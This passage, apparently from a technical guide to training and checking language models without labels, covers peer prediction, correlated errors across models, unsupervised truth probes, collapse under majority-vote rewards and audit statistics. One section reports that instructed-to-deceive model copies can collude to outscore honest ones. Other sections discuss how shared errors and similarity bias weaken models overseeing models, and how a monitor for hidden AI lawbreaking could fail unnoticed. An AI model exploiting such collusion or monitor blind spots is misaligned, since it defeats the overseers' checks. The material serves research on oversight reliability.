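| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers than to correct ones. Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and using the best one.

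### Participants that lie together

The theorems cover only the case where one participant lies and the others are honest, so they give no protection against collusion. Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

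These participants could not communicate, but they came from the same model and had the same instruction to deceive, which was apparently enough to make their false answers predict one another. A developer who trains copies of one model against each other should expect the same problem, because any change that training makes to one copy will usually appear in all of them.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

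Even models from different companies make errors that are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on a test with four options per question, this happened 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

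Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. On the four-option test, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts that two models from different companies will agree on errors 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above. Even models from different companies may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

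Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake. This would affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real errors. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because weak models also agreed much more often than they would by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

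κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with their actual accuracies would agree if their answers were otherwise independent. By chance, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% and make the same mistake on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a guess. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

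Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's leading models share a larger proportion of their mistakes, and these are the models developers would most like to use to check one another.

Shared errors also affect how models judge other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too, and underrates more accurate models, because it marks their right answers wrong on questions where it errs. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

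### How much a second model adds

Two models may fail on the same questions, and when they do, they may also give the same wrong answer. The table shows the effect of both kinds of overlap for two models that are each right 80% of the time. The second column is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The last column is the share of the first model's errors for which the second model gives the same wrong answer.

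| Both wrong on | Same wrong answer | Accuracy when they agree | First model's errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of questions | 33% | 98.0% | 7% |
| 4% | 60% | 96.4% | 12% |
| 12% | 33% | 94.7% | 20% |
| 12% | 60% | 90.9% | 36% |
| 12% | 74% | 89.0% | 44% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

The top row describes independent models, and the bottom row describes two copies of one model. The 60% and 74% come from Kim and colleagues' results, while the 12% is an assumption. If a developer rewards answers that both models give, wrong answers receive 2% of the rewards in the top row and 9% in the fourth.

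Adding more models helps less than it seems. If n models give numerical estimates whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ at 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

A weaker second model can therefore be the better choice if it fails on different questions. Suppose the second model is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first model's. On four-option questions, the two models agree 58% of the time, and the answer they agree on is right in 96.6% of those cases. The stronger second model in the fourth row agrees with the first on 79% of questions, but the shared answer is right in only 90.9% of those cases. Using the weaker model therefore gives developers fewer but more reliable answers to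 train on. To find out whether two models fail on different questions, developers need to compare their mistakes on questions with known answers.

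## Checking a method when the target task has no labels

Training on agreement is most useful for tasks nobody can label, but the lack of labels also makes its failures hard to see. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the model learned to react to unusual formatting instead, its reports would look just as convincing, and the error could stay hidden until it did serious damage.

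A developer can still collect indirect evidence that the method works. A sensible order is to test the method on a similar task that has labels, check that the model suits the method, add whatever supervision exists, and then audit a sample of the results.

### Choosing a labelled stand-in

Researchers tested ICM and the simpler methods on datasets that were balanced, answerable and free of strong distractions. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared several ways of getting it to judge claims:

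- **Prompting** asks the model directly, with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples that the model labelled itself in earlier rounds (bootstrapping).
- **Unsupervised probes** include CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction in which the activations of contradictory statements differ most.
- **An easy-to-hard probe** learns from correct labels on a very simple task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

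For comparison, the researchers also tested a prompt and a probe that used correct labels from the target task. They used bootstrapping instead of the slower ICM.

The unsupervised probes looked better than they would in real use because the researchers used labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and because they took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified mathematics problems. Picking the right end takes few labels. If a probe sorts 75% of claims correctly, it has only a 1.4% chance of getting half or more of 20 labelled claims wrong.

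### Distracting features

The first datasets tested whether a distraction could lead methods away from the correct answer. Each example had a school mathematics question from GSM8K with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to choose the better one. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense shifted most by less than 2.

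The drop shows that a method may return an expert's opinion when the developer wants an independent judgement, which matters most where experts are wrong. It doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to judge the mathematics, because trusting a professor is usually reasonable.

The next test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' ratings. Here the data already contained the distracting feature, political leaning. When Canavan and colleagues asked about a statement's political leaning, every method gave answers that matched the leaning better than factual correctness. When they asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that matched the leaning better. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched the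 comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness.

A developer can look for this problem on the target task without knowing any right answers, by comparing the method's verdicts with features that are easy to label, such as length, source, sentiment and political leaning. If the length of a scientific claim predicts the method's verdict 90% of the time, the method has probably learned to measure length. The check covers only features that the developer thinks of, and a feature can also predict the verdicts because it correlates with truth.

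### Unbalanced labels

A developer who wants to detect malicious code will probably have many harmless examples and few malicious ones, but can't know the exact proportions. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics training set from 0% to 100%.

CCS and PCA should fail when the solutions in the training set are all wrong or all correct, because researchers first subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. If every solution is wrong, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

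When every solution was correct, both probes got much worse. But when every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. This may be because wrong solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are, so some variation in truth remains after the subtraction, whereas correct solutions are all equally correct, but the experiment doesn't test this. The direction of the imbalance matters, so a developer's stand-in should have the imbalance the target is likely to have.

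The researchers also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers wasn't trained on these sequences, so the proportion of safe ones can't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

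Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could have gained accuracy by recognising the weaker model's commands. Stand-ins often contain clues like this because safe and harmful examples tend to come from different sources.

### Questions without an answer

A good method should also be unsure when a question has no definite answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They measured relative confidence as

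C = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for their averages. Suppose a method gives correct solutions a score of 1 and incorrect ones −1. If it gives half of the political claims 0.1 and the other half −0.1, C is 99%. If it gives them 0.9 and −0.9, C falls to 55%. C also falls when a method merely separates the two sources. If every political claim scored 2, C would be 33%.

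Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but the relative confidence of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was below 60%. Their confidence was about as high on political opinions as on arithmetic. CCS partly separated the examples by source, which the researchers attribute to the unrealistic contrast between the two datasets. A more natural test would include unanswerable questions in the same style as the answerable ones, such as a mathematics problem with a necessary number missing.

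### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining unsupervised training with easy labels. Their probe minimises the CCS loss on the target data plus a supervised loss on the number comparisons. They hoped that CCS would find the salient features of the target and that the easy labels would rule out the irrelevant ones.

They also tried combining up to 256 probes, in case at least one had found the truth. In one version, the program adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on half or more of the examples. This can't help if most of the probes follow the professor, because the consensus will follow him too. Another version weights each probe by its performance on the easy task:

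weight ∝ exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This weighting discards probes unrelated to truth, but a probe for "what a professor would say" might also do well on number comparisons.

Both ideas sometimes helped, and the PCA ensembles resisted the political distraction, but neither was reliable across the tests. Cluster normalization, which had helped on Mistral-7B, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA under the sycophancy cue. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, and other kinds of consistency might do better. A developer should test an ensemble on the stand-in like any other method, because it can still give a bad result.

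### Whether the model suits the method

The same training can improve one model and ruin another. He and colleagues propose a measure, the Model Collapse Step, for choosing which base model to train by reinforcement learning. They train each candidate on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. It is 0 when every rollout gives the same wrong answer.

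Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained on true answers. The training step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains at least as well as the usual alternative, which compares a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt with its chance of solving it at least once in 256. That alternative doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

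Updating the model after every question makes the test quicker by speeding up collapse, and it roughly preserves the ranking. With this setting, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers.

The correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups, though, since three of the models collapsed almost at once and four lasted more than 100 steps. It may not help to choose between two good models. He et al. also found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, which would suggest that the smaller model has more to gain. But in a separate study of training with limited labels by Wang, Lu and others, training with true answers raised the smaller model's AIME 2024 score by 7.8 points and the larger one's by 14.2. The two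 studies used different settings, so the conflict between their results is only a warning.

He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no true answers, but calculating reward accuracy requires them, so a developer has to run the test on a labelled substitute task. The result predicts gains from training on true answers better than it predicts gains from training on votes alone. Because larger models in both the Qwen and Llama families collapsed sooner than smaller ones, the developer should test the model they intend to train rather than a smaller version.

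### Labels for easier questions

When people can't label the target task, they can often label an easier version. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on the easy examples and hoping the improvement carries over to the hard ones. Interest in the idea grew after Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this in finer steps. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of every question with a formula from educational testing:

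P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 correctly answers a question of difficulty 0 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 12% of the time. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine groups.

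The models improved most on questions about as hard as the ones they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models became less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth of questions improved accuracy on the next few difficulty groups but not on the harder half. On ARC, a set of science questions, almost none of the gains carried over.

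These results may be too pessimistic about transfer in practice. The training sets were tiny: a tenth of ARC is only 117 questions, and a tenth of the smallest benchmark is about 76. Kordi and colleagues also measured difficulty for models, which had little to do with difficulty for people. A developer with a labelling problem cares about the gap between questions that people can and can't check. Questions that people find easy may include many that models find hard, which would make the transfer easier than the ten groups suggest.

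The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 small planning and graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems.

Whether training transfers to a harder task can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. *MetaLint* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 50,000 examples of Python code with rule violations that a program can easily detect, and tested it on violations that are harder to detect. Training helped with the harder violations when each prompt described the rule in question. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with a general request to find problems in the code, the model's score for detecting the harder violations was zero, because it had learned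 to apply a stated rule rather than to recognise bad code in general.

To check whether a method transfers from easy questions to harder ones, a developer can divide the labelled examples into several levels of difficulty, train only on the easiest, and test on the others. If the accuracy gain falls from 12 points on the second level to 5 on the third and 1 on the fourth, the developer has little reason to expect a gain on unlabelled questions that are harder still.

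### A few labels mixed into training

When people can label some of the target questions, rewarding correct answers on those and majority answers on the rest gives disappointing results. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six tests.

| Source of the rewards | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
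|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference. Training on that fifth alone, without any votes, worked better than training on the mixture, so the votes were doing harm that the labels weren't enough to offset.

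Wang and colleagues' own method, CARE, chooses which questions to label. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

where A contains the GRPO advantages of the rollouts under the true answer and Ã their advantages under the vote. Suppose five of eight rollouts solve the triangle problem as 312 and three give the correct 468. The vote gives the five an advantage of 0.77 and the three −1.29, the true answer reverses the signs, and s is 5.7. If none of the eight rollouts is right, the true answer gives no advantage to any of them, and s is 2.8. If the vote is right, s is 0. The best questions to label are therefore those where the vote is wrong but some rollouts are right.

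Calculating s requires the label, so CARE trains two small networks to predict it from features such as the split of the votes, the length of the answers and the model's activations. It keeps the votes that look most reliable, gets labels for the doubtful questions with the highest predicted s, and drops the rest. Dropping doubtful votes probably accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers used the true s to choose which questions to label but kept the votes on all the others, the 8B model reached only 39.5%.

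*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that simply mixing labelled and unlabelled questions adds little. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled questions gave an average accuracy of 39.4% on six mathematics tests, and adding 3,000 unlabelled questions raised it by 0.6 points. The best unsupervised method reached 38.3% with 45,000 unlabelled questions, which was still below the result from the 1,000 labelled questions alone.

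TraPO chooses which unlabelled questions to train on by comparing them with labelled ones over the course of training. In each pass through the data, it records the share of rollouts that are correct for each labelled question and the share that match the majority answer for each unlabelled one. It then trains on the unlabelled questions whose records are most similar to the average record for labelled questions. This raised accuracy to 42.6%.

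One weakness of the selection rule is that a wrong answer that gradually becomes more common on an unlabelled question can produce the same record as correct answers whose share of rollouts on labelled questions rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. The higher accuracy suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit. But the result needs confirming on another model, because the one used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved on MATH-500, one of the six tests, when trained with random rewards.

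Labels can also be used to train a separate judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) used a few labelled examples to train a small classifier that decides whether a chain of reasoning is valid, and used it to filter pseudo-labels. On mathematics problems and questions about images, this matched the accuracy of training with 10 to 15 times as many labels.

In all of these cases, the developer should first train on the labelled examples alone. If adding unlabelled data doesn't improve the results, the simpler method is better.

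### Answers that become known later

Some tasks have no labels yet but will get them later. A forecast about an election gets a label on election day, and a prediction about a new material gets one when a laboratory makes the material. The developer should save dated copies of the model's answers, so that nobody can revise them after the event, and score them as the outcomes arrive.

The answers that arrive first are a biased sample. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts about whether companies will go bankrupt by the end of the year. By March, the only forecasts with a known outcome are those about companies that have already gone bankrupt, so a model that always predicts bankruptcy would have a perfect record. The developer should wait until the end of the year and then score all 100. Even then, short-term forecasts are weak evidence of how well a model predicts events ten years away.

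### What a small audit can establish

At some point, people have to check a sample of the method's answers on the target task itself. This may be slow and expensive for each item, but a modest number is informative. If n randomly chosen answers have an observed accuracy p, a 95% interval for the true accuracy (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

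| Correct answers in the audit | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,280 of 1,600 | 78% to 82% |

For yes-or-no questions, auditing 100 answers is enough to tell a useful method from one that guesses. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the method's accuracy takes about four times as many answers.

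To compare a model before and after training, the developer should audit the same questions both times. Suppose accuracy rises from 71 to 80 out of 100. If the two audits used separate samples of questions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. If they used the same questions, and training corrected 12 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance 3.5% of the time.

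Detecting rare failures requires larger audits. If a method makes a serious mistake in 3% of cases, an audit of 100 cases has a 4.8% chance of finding no serious mistakes. Such a result therefore rules out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

These calculations hold only if the audited answers resemble the rest. On a task that is hard to label, auditors may be able to check only the easier items. Suppose they can check 30% of the answers and find that 80% of those are correct. If nothing is known about the other 70%, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, however many of the checkable answers they audit. It is better to draw the sample at random first and then spend whatever time each item needs. If some items still can't be checked, the developer should report how many there are and not replace them with easier ones.

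Auditors can also be wrong, particularly if they read a persuasive answer before forming their own view, so they should work out their own answer first where they can. It also helps to have two people audit some of the same items, since frequent disagreement means the audit is less precise than the formula suggests.

### Controls and reasons to stop

Before running any of these controls, the developer should decide what result would stop the work. A bad result is easy to excuse afterwards, especially when the training reward is still rising. The table includes controls from earlier sections, and not every control applies to every method.

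| Control | Mistake it exposes | Result that should halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Train with random rewards and change nothing else | A gain that comes from the training procedure | Random rewards produce about the same gain |
| Train on the labelled examples alone | Unlabelled data that add nothing or do harm | The labelled examples alone do as well |
| Add an expert's opinion to the stand-in, right in half the cases and wrong in the others | Verdicts that copy the opinion | Accuracy depends on whether the expert is right |
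| Compare verdicts on the target with length, source and sentiment | A distracting feature in place of truth | Verdicts follow one feature closely, with no good reason |
| Give the stand-in the balance expected in the target | A method that works only on balanced data | It can't rank known harmful cases above safe ones |
| Include questions that have no answer | Unfounded confidence | Confidence is as high as on answerable questions |
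| Start training from false descriptions | A reconstruction score that doesn't depend on truth | The final score is about the same |
| Include a few items with known meanings in a round trip | Errors that cancel on the way back | The known items are wrong and the round trip still succeeds |
| Test on labelled questions every 10 to 20 steps | Collapse | Accuracy falls at two tests in a row while the reward rises |
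| Count the most common final answer across unrelated questions | A shared preference for one answer | Its share rises to several times the starting level |
| Audit a random sample from the target | A stand-in that didn't resemble the target | The lower end of the interval is below the accuracy required |
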